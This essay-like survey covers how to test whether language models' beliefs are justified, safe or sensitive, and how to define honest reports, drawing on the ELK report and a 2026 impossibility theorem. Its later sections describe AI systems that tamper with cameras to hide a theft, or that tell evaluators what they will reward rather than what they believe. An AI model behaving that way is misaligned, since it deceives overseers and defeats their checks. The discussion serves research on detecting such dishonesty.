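| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 | 8.7 | 43.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 0.4 | 8.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 70.2 | 13.8 |
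| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 55.0 | 2.3 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 | 26.9 | 1.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

Zhang and colleagues do not treat either claim as the correct answer, but one is more probable by Bayes' theorem. If we take the records at face value and start with equal credences, the odds for the better source's claim are (7/8 × 1/2) to (1/8 × 1/2), or 7 to 1. A model that always chose the more probable claim would therefore switch every time the records were exchanged, an effect of 100 points. Qwen3.8-27B's choices did not depend on the records at all, although it could nearly always identify the better one.

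How much a piece of evidence influences a model also depends on the task and the instructions. In the test shown in the table, GPT-6 Sol's choices hardly depended on whether observations were separate, but in a simpler comparison of two speakers the effect was 42.3 points. Two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters received a well-organised list of the relevant facts, and adding a general principle for weighing evidence then raised the effect of exchanging records by 39.2 points in one and 47.2 in the other. Both models could use the records but mostly didn't without the instruction.

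A tester also has to check that apparent evidence in the context is real evidence. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, describe an agent that calls a "risk expert" tool, which passes the question to another language model. The second model replies "High risk", and the agent's software stores the reply as an observation, as it would a sensor reading. They call this *semantic laundering*, because a weakly supported claim is treated as an observation just by passing through a trusted interface.

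They add that a better second model could not solve the problem, since its output would still not be an observation. That claim is too strong, because testimony from a reliable source can be good evidence. Suppose two models are each right on 80% of yes-or-no questions and make their mistakes independently. Both are right 64% of the time and both are wrong 4% of the time, so when they agree, they are right with probability 0.64/0.68, or about 0.94. If they make all the same mistakes, they always agree, and the probability stays at 0.80. The value of the second model's agreement therefore depends on whether its errors are independent of the first's, which a tester can measure.

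### The training data

When a chatbot answers from memory, any support for the answer must come from its training. A tester can try to trace the answer to training documents that give good reasons for it, as Fierro and colleagues propose for justified and virtuous belief. This method can mislead mainly when a document influenced the answer without giving any good reason for it.

In *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, Reynolds (2026) argues that training passes on a connection to the facts only if it preserves the effects of corrections that people made by checking the facts. Reynolds's example is propaganda, which can leave traces in a model as lasting as those of a scientific literature, even though propagandists revise their texts to suit an audience or a party line rather than correcting them against measurements as scientists do. Reynolds calls a connection inherited through training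 *derivative answerability*. *Live answerability* also requires a current route, such as a search tool or a sensor, by which new facts can affect the output.

The same claim can be well supported or barely supported. "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead" has strong support when it comes from a calibrated instrument that technicians regularly check. It has very little when a model writes it because such numbers are common in laboratory reports.

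Reynolds proposes describing a model, together with its tools and human reviewers, by a *truth-tracking profile*. The profile lists the routes by which facts can affect the output and how those routes check one another. To correct a new error, the system needs

- access to the relevant facts,
- a way to detect that the output doesn't fit them,
- a check that doesn't repeat the original error,
- a discrepancy specific enough to guide a response, and
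- the ability to improve the output in time.

The profile is meant to predict where a model will succeed. A search tool should help with medical questions that published guidelines answer, but not with questions that depend on a patient's current blood pressure. A measuring device should help with the second kind but not the first. Reynolds also expects training to preserve general patterns better than exact details such as quotations and lists of authors. If so, the same documents could support a model's summary of a field but not its references. Reynolds has so far tried the comparison method only on simulated data, so these remain predictions. Even a correct profile wouldn't settle how good the routes must be for a belief to count as justified.

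### The reliability of the process

In 1979, the philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed *process reliabilism*, the theory that a belief is justified if the process that produced it is reliable. A process is reliable if most of the beliefs it produces are true. Goldman left the required share vague, but it must be well above one half. A belief that comes from an inference is justified if the beliefs it started from are justified and the inference usually produces true beliefs from true ones. The believer doesn't have to know that the process is reliable or be able to give a reason, so a model that can't explain itself accurately could still have justified beliefs.

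The test is to measure how often the process gives right answers. Its main flaw is that the process behind any answer is an instance of many types of process, which philosophers call the *generality problem*. In an example from *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (Conee and Feldman, 1998), Smith looks out of a window and sees a maple tree. The process that produces her belief is an instance of seeing, of classifying a tree by the shape of its leaves, and of classifying a tree behind a solid obstruction, since the window is solid. These types differ widely in reliability, so the theory can't be applied until someone specifies which one counts.

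Suppose a model correctly names the river that runs through a small town. It is right on 95% of geography questions, 60% of questions about small towns, and 85% of questions worded like this one. If justification requires 90% accuracy, the belief is justified when the process is described as "answering geography questions" but not under either of the other two descriptions. The 95% is weak evidence about this answer because questions about small towns may be a small part of the test. If 400 of 10,000 geography questions are about small towns, the model can get only 240 of those right and still score 95% overall by correctly answering 9,260 of the other 9,600 (about 96.5%).

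Describing the process as narrowly as possible can make every true belief justified, even a guess. Suppose the randomness in the model's output is switched off and we describe the process as "answering exactly this question in exactly this context". That process is 100% reliable if the answer is right and 0% reliable if it is wrong. Calibration raises a similar problem, since each answer belongs to many sets of answers.

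Conee and Feldman require a solution to follow a general rule, give plausible verdicts, and rely on reliability without bringing in another standard, such as good evidence, under a different name. They argue that no proposal meets all three requirements. There have been several attempts since.

One way to describe how a model reached a belief is to use the description ordinary people would give. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an experiment by Martin Jönsson in which people watched characters reach conclusions and mostly agreed on which verb described how they did it. Someone who watched a model name the river might say that it "remembered". This description is too broad to help, because remembering capitals may be reliable when remembering rivers in small towns isn't. Conee and Feldman give a similar example, in which a quick glance can justify the belief that there is a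 tree in the garden but not a belief about exactly how many leaves it has.

James Beebe proposed measuring reliability over the broadest class of cases that no statistically relevant factor divides further. This rules out "geography" as the class, because the size of the town affects accuracy. If wording also affects accuracy for small towns, the class has to be narrower. Critics reply that the rule may fail to pick out a single process, or may keep narrowing the class until being reliable is the same as being true.

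In *Algorithm and Parameters*, Lyons identifies the process by the step-by-step procedure that produced the belief and the general conditions that affect how it runs. These conditions include lighting, attention and drunkenness for a person, and might include temperature and context length for a language model. Suppose that half of the model's answers about small towns come from recalling a fact, which is right 95% of the time, and half from guessing from the town's name, which is right 25% of the time. The model is right 60% of the time overall, but that is not the reliability of either procedure. The answer about the river is justified if the model recalled it and not if it guessed.

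This proposal suits language models best, because researchers can rerun a model and intervene on its activations. Cheang and colleagues already tried to separate answers that use an association with the subject from answers that don't, by blocking the information flowing from the subject's name. But Lyons relies on psychologists to identify the procedures that people use, and researchers don't yet have a comparable list for language models.

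Researchers could also use Reynolds's profiles to define the process by the routes that connect the facts to the answer. Naming the river from memory would then be a different process from looking it up. Reynolds requires researchers to fix these descriptions before they see the results, so they cannot choose whichever process gives the verdict they want.

### Reliability without access to reasons

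Internalists object that reliability isn't enough for justification. Laurence BonJour gives the example of Norman, who has perfectly reliable clairvoyance but no evidence for or against having it. One day he comes to believe, for no apparent reason, that the President is in New York. The belief comes from a reliable process, yet it seems unjustified, because from Norman's point of view it is no better than a hunch.

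*The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (Hila, 2024) applies this standard to chatbots. Hila argues that chatbots reliably pass on information that people have already justified, but don't understand why it is true. On Hila's view, knowledge requires justification that the thinker can reflect on, so chatbots don't have knowledge even though they are reliable.

Reliabilists have several replies. Goldman later suggested that people judge a belief by comparing the process that produced it with mental lists of reliable and unreliable processes. Clairvoyance resembles processes that most people distrust, so they call Norman's belief unjustified even when told that his power works. This explains why people have the intuition but doesn't show that it is wrong. In earlier work, Lyons proposed that a belief that doesn't come from inference is justified only if it comes from a system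 that developed through learning and innate constraints. Norman's power would fail this condition if, for example, it came from an accident with radioactive waste. A language model's recall develops through learning, but it is unclear what would count as an innate constraint in a network.

Internalists face their own difficulty, because young children seem to know many things that they cannot justify. It is also hard to tell when a language model meets the internalist standard. A model can produce a reason on request for almost any answer, so the tester would have to show that the reason was available to the model before it answered and that the model relied on it.

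A user's justification for believing a model's answer can differ from the model's own. A user who has seen the model's record on similar questions has a reason to believe its answer, and the model may lack that reason. Hila's main worry is that users will accept reliable answers and stop trying to understand the grounds for them. This worry applies whether or not the model's own beliefs are justified.

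The two views also disagree about models trained on false text. A simple reliabilist would say that the model trained on an encyclopedia in which every capital is wrong has unjustified beliefs about capitals, because its answers come from an unreliable process. An internalist could say that its beliefs are as well justified as those of a model trained on an accurate encyclopedia, since each model followed the evidence it had. Reliabilists face the same objection about people whom an evil demon deceives with realistic illusions, and some answer that these people's beliefs are blameless but not justified.

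A model's check of its own reliability can be circular. In an example by Jonathan Vogel, Roxanne trusts her car's fuel gauge without any evidence that it works. Each time it reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full and therefore that the gauge was right. After many readings she infers that the gauge is reliable, but she has never tested it. Similarly, a model that answers 1,000 questions and then grades the answers from the same memory may give itself a good score whether or not the answers are correct.

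### Justification logic

Epistemic logic can express that an agent knows p, but not why. *Justification logic*, which the logician Sergei Artemov began to develop in the 1990s, adds the reason to the formula. In this logic, *t* : p means "t justifies p", and there are rules for combining reasons.

- *Application*: if *s* : (p → q) and *t* : p, then (*s* · *t*) : q.
- *Sum*: if *s* : p, then (*s* + *t*) : p.
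- *Checking*, in some versions: if *t* : p, then !*t* : (*t* : p), where !*t* is a verification that t justifies p.

Suppose *t* is an airline's report that a flight is late, and *s* is a timetable showing that anyone on a late flight will miss the last train. Then *s* · *t* justifies the conclusion that a traveller on that flight will miss the train. This expression shows where the conclusion came from. Longer arguments have longer expressions, which helps with the problem of logical omniscience because a tester can require a justification short enough for the agent to have worked out.

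To apply the logic to a language model, a tester would need to list the model's basic reasons, such as passages in its context, tool results and training documents. The tester would also need to specify what each one justifies, because the logic takes this as given. An agent that records its sources comes closest to supplying such a list. Romanchuk and Bondar propose recording the observations and inference rules behind each claim for a similar purpose, though their proposal isn't a system of justification logic.

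The tester would also need evidence that the model had combined the reasons. The formula (*s* · *t*) : q is true even if the model guessed that the traveller would miss the train without ever connecting the timetable with the report. Artemov's logic therefore describes which reasons support a belief but doesn't represent the basing relation, which is whether the model holds the belief because of those reasons.

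Another difficulty with the sum rule is that a further reason can never take away a justification, although in ordinary life it can. Suppose Alice sees a vase that looks red, and a friend then tells her that it is a white vase under red light. She is then no longer justified in believing that the vase is red. A model that reads a retraction of an article it relied on is in the same position, so the logic would need an extra rule for withdrawing reasons.

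### Sensitivity and safety

Gettier showed that a justified belief can still be true by luck. *Sensitivity* and *safety* are two conditions meant to exclude such luck, and both depend on what would have happened in other circumstances.

On Robert Nozick's *tracking* account of knowledge, someone who truly believes p knows it if two further things hold:

1. if p had been false, she would not have believed p by the same method (sensitivity), and
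2. if p had been true in slightly different circumstances, she would still have believed p by that method.

Safety, which Ernest Sosa, Timothy Williamson and Duncan Pritchard defend, requires that the believer could not easily have been wrong. Zhao, in *A Dilemma for Globalized Safety*, defines it as follows:

S's belief that p, formed on basis B, is safe if and only if p is true in all nearby possible worlds where S believes p on basis B.

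Zhao gives the example of someone who reads "12:00" on a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Her belief that it is 12:00 is true, but she could easily have looked a minute earlier and formed the same belief when it was false. The belief is also insensitive, because at 11:59 she would still have believed it was 12:00.

Testing whether a model's belief that p is sensitive would require training a second model in the same way on the text that would have existed if p had been false. If Melbourne were the capital of Australia, newspapers, atlases and government websites would say so. A model trained on them would presumably answer "Melbourne" when asked for the capital, so the original model's belief that Canberra is the capital is sensitive.

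A model's belief is sensitive only if it follows the training text and the text follows the facts. Replacing "Canberra" with "Melbourne" in the training data tests only the first requirement. The *Social Priors* experiments, which trained models to treat invented claims as true, show that a model's beliefs can follow its training. To see how the second requirement can fail, suppose that a king's famous last words really were his last words, but that writers repeat them only because they make a good story. They would have written the same thing if the king had said something else, so a model's belief in the story is insensitive, even though a model trained on edited text would change its answer and appear to pass.

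A test of safety keeps the facts fixed and makes small changes to the conditions under which the model answers. Suppose a tester uses 20 wordings of a question, samples 10 answers to each, and repeats this with five versions of the model trained from different random starting points. If 30 of the 1,000 answers (3%) are wrong, whether the model could "easily" have been wrong depends on a threshold that philosophers leave vague. The pattern of errors also matters. If all 30 come from one version, the original answer may have depended on luck in training even though rewording doesn't affect it.

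This test is stricter than Zhao's definition. If a rewording makes the model answer "Sydney", the model has a false belief, but in a different proposition. Canberra would still be the capital in every nearby situation in which the model believed that it was. By Zhao's definition, even a lucky guess about a stable fact is therefore safe. The test is useful only if any wrong answer to the same question counts against the original belief.

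A belief can be safe but not sensitive. Suppose a model without internet access believes that the Eiffel Tower is standing today. The tower could not easily have fallen since the model's training ended, so the belief is safe. But if the tower had collapsed last week, the model would still believe it was standing, so the belief isn't sensitive. Most people would say the model, like a person who hasn't read today's news, knows that the tower is standing. This counts in favour of safety as a condition on knowledge. For questions about last week's news, however, a user has good reason to want sensitivity, and so a model with a live source of information.

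### Necessary truths

Neither condition works well for mathematics. 12 × 13 could not have been anything but 156, so there is no possible situation where the claim is false and we could test what a model would believe. Training a model on text that gives the product as 157 would only make the text false, because the product would still be 156.

The definition of safety has the opposite problem, because every belief in a necessary truth satisfies it. Zhao repeats Pritchard's example of Mathema, who works out 12 × 13 on a broken calculator that displays random numbers. It happens to display 156. Mathema's belief that the answer is 156 could not have been false, but he doesn't know it.

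Pritchard solves this by counting every belief that Mathema could easily have formed on the same basis, including the false belief that 12 × 13 is 157. Williamson also counts closely related beliefs formed on a similar basis. For a language model, this means asking the same question many times and adding questions such as 12 × 14 and 13 × 13, because a model that guessed 156 by luck will soon give a wrong answer.

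The tester must then decide which questions are close enough, which raises the generality problem again. In a case by Sven Bernecker, Mia asks a customer in a bar about a football match and learns that it was a tie. The bar's customers are reliable about who won or whether the teams tied, but often wrong about exact scores. Mia seems to know that the match was a tie, although the customer could easily have told her a wrong score. A model may likewise be reliable about the winners of matches but not the scores, so errors about scores shouldn't count against its belief about the winner.

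Zhao argues that no choice of which related beliefs to count makes the safety test give the right verdict in every case. In one case, Roger's friend Novak wrongly believes that the British intelligence service keeps living brains in vats, and lies to Roger by saying it doesn't. Roger's belief is true only because Novak's mistake and lie cancel out. But it counts as safe, because the technology doesn't exist and Novak is reliable about everything else. A defender of safety could also count the false belief Roger might have formed about what Novak thinks. Zhao replies that counting such beliefs would wrongly rule out knowledge in other cases where someone learns from a speaker who doesn't believe what she says.

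### A certificate of warrant for recommendations

People ask chatbots many questions whose answers a tester can't look up, such as whether a laptop or a tablet is better for a college student. Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, adapt the idea behind safety to these cases by testing how widely a model's choice between two options stays the same.

They first ask the same question ten more times with random sampling. Then they reword it without changing the decision, for example by reversing the order of the options. Next they make the context narrower, as by changing "managers" to "HR managers". Finally they make it broader or move to a related context, such as "employees". The result determines the category:

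- *No Warrant*: the choice changes when they repeat or reword the question.
- *Conditional Warrant*: it changes only in narrower contexts, or in those and wider or related ones.
- *Basic Warrant*: it changes only in wider or related contexts.
- *Strong Warrant*: it never changes.

They tested seven models on 100 questions. The table gives the number of recommendations in each category for four of them.

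| Model | No Warrant | Conditional | Basic | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81 | 3 | 1 | 15 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 78 | 8 | 5 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30 | 25 | 14 | 31 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 26 | 13 | 36 |

The certificate sometimes differed sharply from a model's stated confidence. Two models gave 100% confidence in their answers on whether a musician should prefer to sell 100 tickets for a venue with 100 seats or 750 tickets for one with 1,000. But their choices changed when Vardi and Sedoc repeated or reworded the question. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave only 45% confidence in its answer on whether Spanish or Russian is more useful to learn, but its choice passed every test.

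The rule is strict because a single change counts as a failure. A model that chooses its preferred option 95% of the time has a 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, probability of choosing it in all ten repetitions. It would receive No Warrant about 40% of the time even if the question were never reworded. Passing is also limited evidence, since a finite set of tests can always miss a context that would have changed the choice.

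Vardi and Sedoc checked the categories against human judgement. People tended to agree with one another more on questions where a model's recommendation had stronger warrant, with rank correlations from 0.15 to 0.59. On 40 further questions that experts had helped sort into the four categories, six models' certificates matched the intended category 30% to 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random assignment.

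The certificate does not require truth, as safety does. A model that always prefers job applicants from one country would give stable recommendations and could receive Strong Warrant, and people who share the prejudice would agree with it. Passing therefore shows that the choice is stable in the contexts tested, not that it is good. Failing is still a good reason to look for other grounds before acting on a recommendation.

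## Defining honest reports of what a model believes

Even a well-founded belief doesn't help a user if the model's answer doesn't match it. We can't tell whether a model has reported a belief honestly without knowing what it believes, so a definition of honesty depends on a definition of belief.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) distinguish *truthfulness* from *honesty* in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. An answer is truthful if it is true, and honest if the speaker believes it. In their example, a football referee relies on linesmen, who are right 99% of the time, to tell him whether a player is offside. If they wrongly report an offside and he repeats it, he is honest but not truthful, because he lacked the information he needed. Another referee has linesmen who never make mistakes, but he wrongly suspects them of taking bribes and overrules a correct report. He is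 also honest but not truthful, even though he had the information he needed. If he had gone along with the linesmen to avoid an argument, he would have been truthful but dishonest.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

Honesty matters most when nobody can check the answer. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, asks how to train a system to report what it knows about things its trainers can't observe. In the report's example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. It predicts what a camera will show after each possible series of actions and chooses actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of those actions might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. The system has to take the tampering into account to predict the video correctly, so it seems to know about it. The owner would like to ask the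 system whether the diamond is still on the pedestal.

An obvious method is to add a *reporter*, a component that reads the predictor's internal activations and answers questions, and to train it on simple cases in which people are sure of the answer. But two different kinds of reporter would give the same answers in these cases and so do equally well in training. A *direct translator* puts the predictor's conclusions into human terms, while a *human simulator* predicts what a person watching the video would believe. After a theft that leaves no trace on camera, the human simulator would report that the diamond is safe. If people mislabel some training cases, the human simulator scores higher than the direct translator because it reproduces their mistakes.

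Christiano and colleagues look for clear failures of honesty instead of trying to define it. In these failures, the model understands the question, gives a plainly wrong answer and knows that the answer is wrong. They think a model is most likely to know this when it correctly predicts the visible effects of an event but denies that the event happened.

### The weather reporter

Friedl and colleagues state the problem formally, using the example of an AI weather reporter. It receives a report of the temperature, rainfall and wind speed, along with a question such as "Was the sun shining?", but nobody has measured the sunshine.

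They represent this situation with a *causal influence diagram*, a network of variables in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second. The diagram has three kinds of variable:

- *Chance variables* describe the environment. Here they are the three measurements, the sunshine Y and the question Q.
- The *decision variable* D is the agent's answer. An arrow into D means that the agent has that piece of information when it answers.
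- The *utility variable* U is the reward that the agent receives in training.

Arrows run from Y to the measurements, since sunshine affects the temperature. No arrow runs from Y to D, because the agent doesn't observe the sunshine, and none runs from Y to U, because the developers don't observe it either and so can't base the reward on it.

A variable is *observable* for an agent making a decision if it has an arrow into that decision, and *latent* otherwise. The same variable can be latent for one person and observable for another. Astronomers had inferred Neptune's position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, but the planet was latent for all of them until Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846. In the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, "latent" means latent for whoever asks the question. The AI may know more because it observes more, or because it draws better conclusions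 from the same data.

The weather reporter's *policy* gives the probability of each answer to each combination of report and question. The right policy can change with the circumstances, for instance if the reports start coming from a hotter country or the wind gauge jams and always shows "no wind". Friedl and colleagues call such changes *distributional shifts* and define an agent as a map from shifts to policies:

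Γ(σ) = π,

where σ is the shift and π is the policy that the agent adopts in response. An agent is *robustly capable* if its policy earns the highest possible expected reward under every shift. Suppose the weather reporter's reward depends on the real wind speed. If it learns that the gauge has jammed, a robustly capable reporter stops repeating "no wind" and estimates the wind from the other measurements.

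### Belief as a causal model

The definition of honesty requires two diagrams. One, M*, describes how the environment really works. The other, Mᴬ, describes how the agent takes it to work. The agent's beliefs are the probabilities that follow from Mᴬ and its observations. An answer y to a question about Y is honest if and only if

Pr(Y = y | observations) ≥ Pr(Y = y′ | observations) for every possible value y′,

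with the probabilities taken from Mᴬ. If the weather reporter gives sunshine a probability of 0.6, cloud 0.2 and fog 0.2, the honest answer is "sunny", even if the day was in fact foggy.

This defines an honest best guess, which may not amount to a belief. If the probabilities were 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, "sunny" would still be the honest answer, although the agent thinks it probably wasn't sunny. Under the formal definition, "I don't know" is never honest, however uncertain the agent is. Friedl and colleagues recognise that a question can also be a request for a credence, and that honesty would then need a different definition.

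They recognise that speaking of belief in AI is controversial, but say they use the everyday notion in a precise way, without claiming that the system has a mind or is conscious. They also rely on Richens and Everitt's 2024 theorem that, in almost all environments of a certain kind, an agent whose behaviour is close to optimal under every shift must have a causal model close to the true one. To respond correctly to a jammed gauge, a hotter country and every other change, the agent must in effect have learned how the variables affect one another. The model can be implicit, so an interpretationist can treat Mᴬ as a summary of how the agent would behave, and a representationalist can look for it in the activations.

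However, the theorem takes the agent's goal as given. The weather reporter's answer "sunny" is evidence that it believes the sun was shining if it aims to be right, but shows only what it expects its evaluators to think if it aims to please them. Interpretationists face this difficulty whenever they infer beliefs and desires together. It is most serious here because people who ask whether a model is honest are unsure of its goal.

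*Honesty Is the Best Policy* (Ward, Belardinelli and colleagues, 2023), an earlier account of deception that shares two authors with the 2026 paper, defined belief through action. Roughly, an agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed that the proposition was true, and would have acted differently had it observed that it was false. Suppose a weather reporter says whatever its evaluators will accept. If it would say "sunny" even after observing fog, then under the 2023 definition its answers show no belief about whether it was sunny, so they cannot misreport one. Under the 2026 definition, the reporter can believe that the day was foggy and be dishonest when it says "sunny". Under the 2023 definition, another decision, such as whether to turn on a lighthouse, could still reveal that belief.

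### When honest answers are true

Honesty and truthfulness coincide when an agent has enough information and uses it well enough. Friedl and colleagues define enough information as being *in a position to know* the value of Y. For every observation o that the agent could make, there must be a single value y such that

Pr(Y = y | observations = o) = 1,

with the probability taken from the true model M*. They also define being in a position to *guess correctly*, which requires that one value always be the most likely and that this value almost always be the true one. They prove that the two conditions are equivalent. Apart from possibilities with zero probability, the condition amounts to Halpern and Moses's definition of knowledge, applied to every observation the agent could make.

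The weather reporter isn't in a position to know whether it's sunny if warm, calm, dry days can be either sunny or foggy. It would be in a position to know if the report also included the output of a light sensor that always reads high in sunshine and low otherwise. A sensor that was right 99% of the time wouldn't be enough, just as the linesmen's 99% accuracy wasn't enough for the referee.

The other condition is capability. Let δ be the agent's largest loss of expected reward under any shift, compared with the best policy. The proof shows that when the agent is in a position to know Y, its probability for the true value is at least 1 − Cδ, where C is a constant that depends on the environment. If C is 5 and δ is 0.04, that probability is at least 0.8. When Cδ is below one half, the true value is always the agent's best guess, so its honest answers are exactly the truthful ones.

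This result applies only to agents that make a single kind of decision, and only if the answer affects nothing but the reward. Chatbots often don't meet the second condition, because people act on what chatbots tell them.

If the developers could check every answer against the truth, they could reward honesty without any of these conditions. With probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, an agent that earns one point for a right answer expects 0.6 points from "sunny" and 0.2 from either alternative, so it does best by honestly giving its best guess. A proper scoring rule such as the Brier score likewise rewards honest reports of credences. But these rules work by rewarding each answer, and the aim here is to train an agent that stays honest after training, when nobody is rewarding it. The developers also can't check answers about the sunshine.

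### The impossibility theorem

The developers must therefore rely on an *evaluator*, a person or mechanism that rewards an answer when it matches the evaluator's best guess. Friedl and colleagues call an agent that always gives the answer its evaluator would judge correct an *evaluation simulator*. The evaluation simulator is a more general version of the human simulator.

The effect of the evaluator's mistakes depends on whether the agent can predict them. Suppose the weather reporter gives sunshine a probability of 0.7 and fog 0.3, and the evaluator gets the weather wrong at random 10% of the time. "Sunny" then earns the reward with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66, and "foggy" with probability 0.34, so the honest report is still the better choice. But if the evaluator always assumes that warm, calm days are sunny, the agent can learn this, and on such days "sunny" earns the reward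 every time. According to one theorem in the paper, if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is a dishonest evaluation simulator.

The main theorem shows that removing all mistakes from training doesn't solve the problem. Suppose that

1. the agent's reward in training is the evaluator's judgement of its answers,
2. the evaluator makes no mistakes in any of the circumstances used for training,
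3. the evaluator does make mistakes in some other circumstances, and
4. the training strategy is *indifferent* between all agents that are robustly capable in the training circumstances, meaning that, for all the developers know, it could produce any of them.

Then the training strategy may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. Friedl and colleagues conclude that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on the agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even with perfect feedback.

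To see how the proof works, suppose all the training reports come from inland towns, where warm, calm, dry days are always sunny. The evaluator assumes such days are sunny everywhere. After training, the agent learns that its reports now come from a coastal town, where 80% of such days are foggy. The table shows what happens on a warm, calm, dry day.

| | Inland, in training | On the coast, after training |
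|---|---|---|
| Most likely weather | Sunny | Foggy |
| Evaluator's judgement | Sunny | Sunny |
| Honest agent's answer | Sunny | Foggy |
| Evaluation simulator's answer | Sunny | Sunny |

In training, both agents give the same answers and earn the full reward, so both behave optimally. A strategy that uses only answers and feedback cannot tell them apart, and it may produce either one under the fourth condition. The simulator's answer on the coast is dishonest because its own model of the world gives fog a probability of 0.8. An agent that believed the inland rule would also say "sunny" on the coast, but it would be making an honest mistake. The proof uses a simulator with an accurate model to rule out this possibility.

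### Which assumptions carry the theorem

The proof relies mainly on the fourth condition, which assumes that training could produce any agent that does well in training. Given that assumption, we only need to show that one of those agents is dishonest elsewhere. The short summary of the theorem omits this condition and so sounds stronger than what the paper proves. Real training isn't strictly indifferent among these agents, since the network it produces also depends on the architecture, the starting parameters and a tendency to find some solutions more easily than others. These factors might favour honest agents. The theorem doesn't rule that out, but it shows that good behaviour in training can't establish it.

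The theorem also doesn't show how likely training is to produce a simulator. The same kind of argument applies to almost any trait. For example, feedback on sums of numbers below a million can't guarantee that a model will add larger numbers correctly, because some possible agent gets all the small sums right and all the large ones wrong. Christiano and colleagues set aside artificial rivals like this, such as a reporter that answers correctly until 2022 and then outputs "banana", because they expect realistic training to avoid them. They take the human simulator seriously because predicting human judgements is a natural way to do well on questions that humans have graded. This claim about what training tends to produce is the real reason for worry, and it needs experimental evidence.

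The proof of the main theorem needs only one simulator that does as well as possible in training. The paper's stronger assumption, that behaviour is optimal under every shift, connects behaviour to belief and supports the results about learnable mistakes and about when honest answers are true. No current language model satisfies this assumption, and a model often gets no signal that its circumstances have changed. A less capable model could still be dishonest, but its behaviour would be weaker evidence of what it believes.

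The paper also assumes that the agent and the developers describe the world with the same variables. If an AI system had no variable for "sunshine", it would be unclear what would count as an honest answer about sunshine. Christiano and colleagues treat this mismatch as a central part of the problem.

### Methods that use internal states

The theorem doesn't cover training that uses the agent's internal states. If developers could read from the weather reporter's activations that it believed the day was foggy, they could penalise it for saying "sunny". Friedl and colleagues suggest research on this kind of feedback.

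Some evidence suggests that reading beliefs this way can work. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2024), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Simple probes, especially in the middle layers, usually recovered the right answer even when the model's output was wrong. But the researchers already knew the right answers. When nobody knows them, Levinstein and Herrmann's objection to truth probes applies, because a probe for "the evaluator would say foggy" could be mistaken for a probe for "foggy".

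Developers therefore need a way to prefer the honest reading. Christiano and colleagues consider penalising complicated reporters, since a human simulator must contain a model of human reasoning, whereas a direct translator needs only something like a dictionary. The penalty could backfire with a very large predictor, because the dictionary might then be more complicated than the model of human reasoning.

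The Alignment Research Center ran a contest for better ideas in early 2022 and received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* describes the main ones and gives a counterexample to each. One proposal uses pairs of situations that look the same on camera, although the diamond is safe in one and gone in the other. A human simulator answers the same way in both, so developers could reward reporters whose answers vary more. But a dishonest reporter could also vary its answers by choosing at random among the stories that fit the video.

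Another proposal penalises abrupt changes in a reporter's answers. Imagine a series of thefts in which the robber puts a fake picture in front of the camera a little faster each time. Eventually the picture goes up between two frames of the video, and the human simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe" although almost nothing has changed in the vault. A direct translator would keep saying "stolen". But if the predictor stored its information as something like sentences, adding "not" would change its internal state only slightly while changing the meaning a lot. The direct translator would then be penalised because its answer would change abruptly.

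The Alignment Research Center rejects a method if it could fail in any plausible imagined case, so these counterexamples don't show that the methods fail on actual language models. For practical use, Christiano and colleagues would train many reporters in different ways and treat an action as dangerous if even one of them reports tampering. They reason that a human simulator gives only the answers a person would reach from the video, so a warning that no person would have given probably comes from a reporter that uses the predictor's knowledge.
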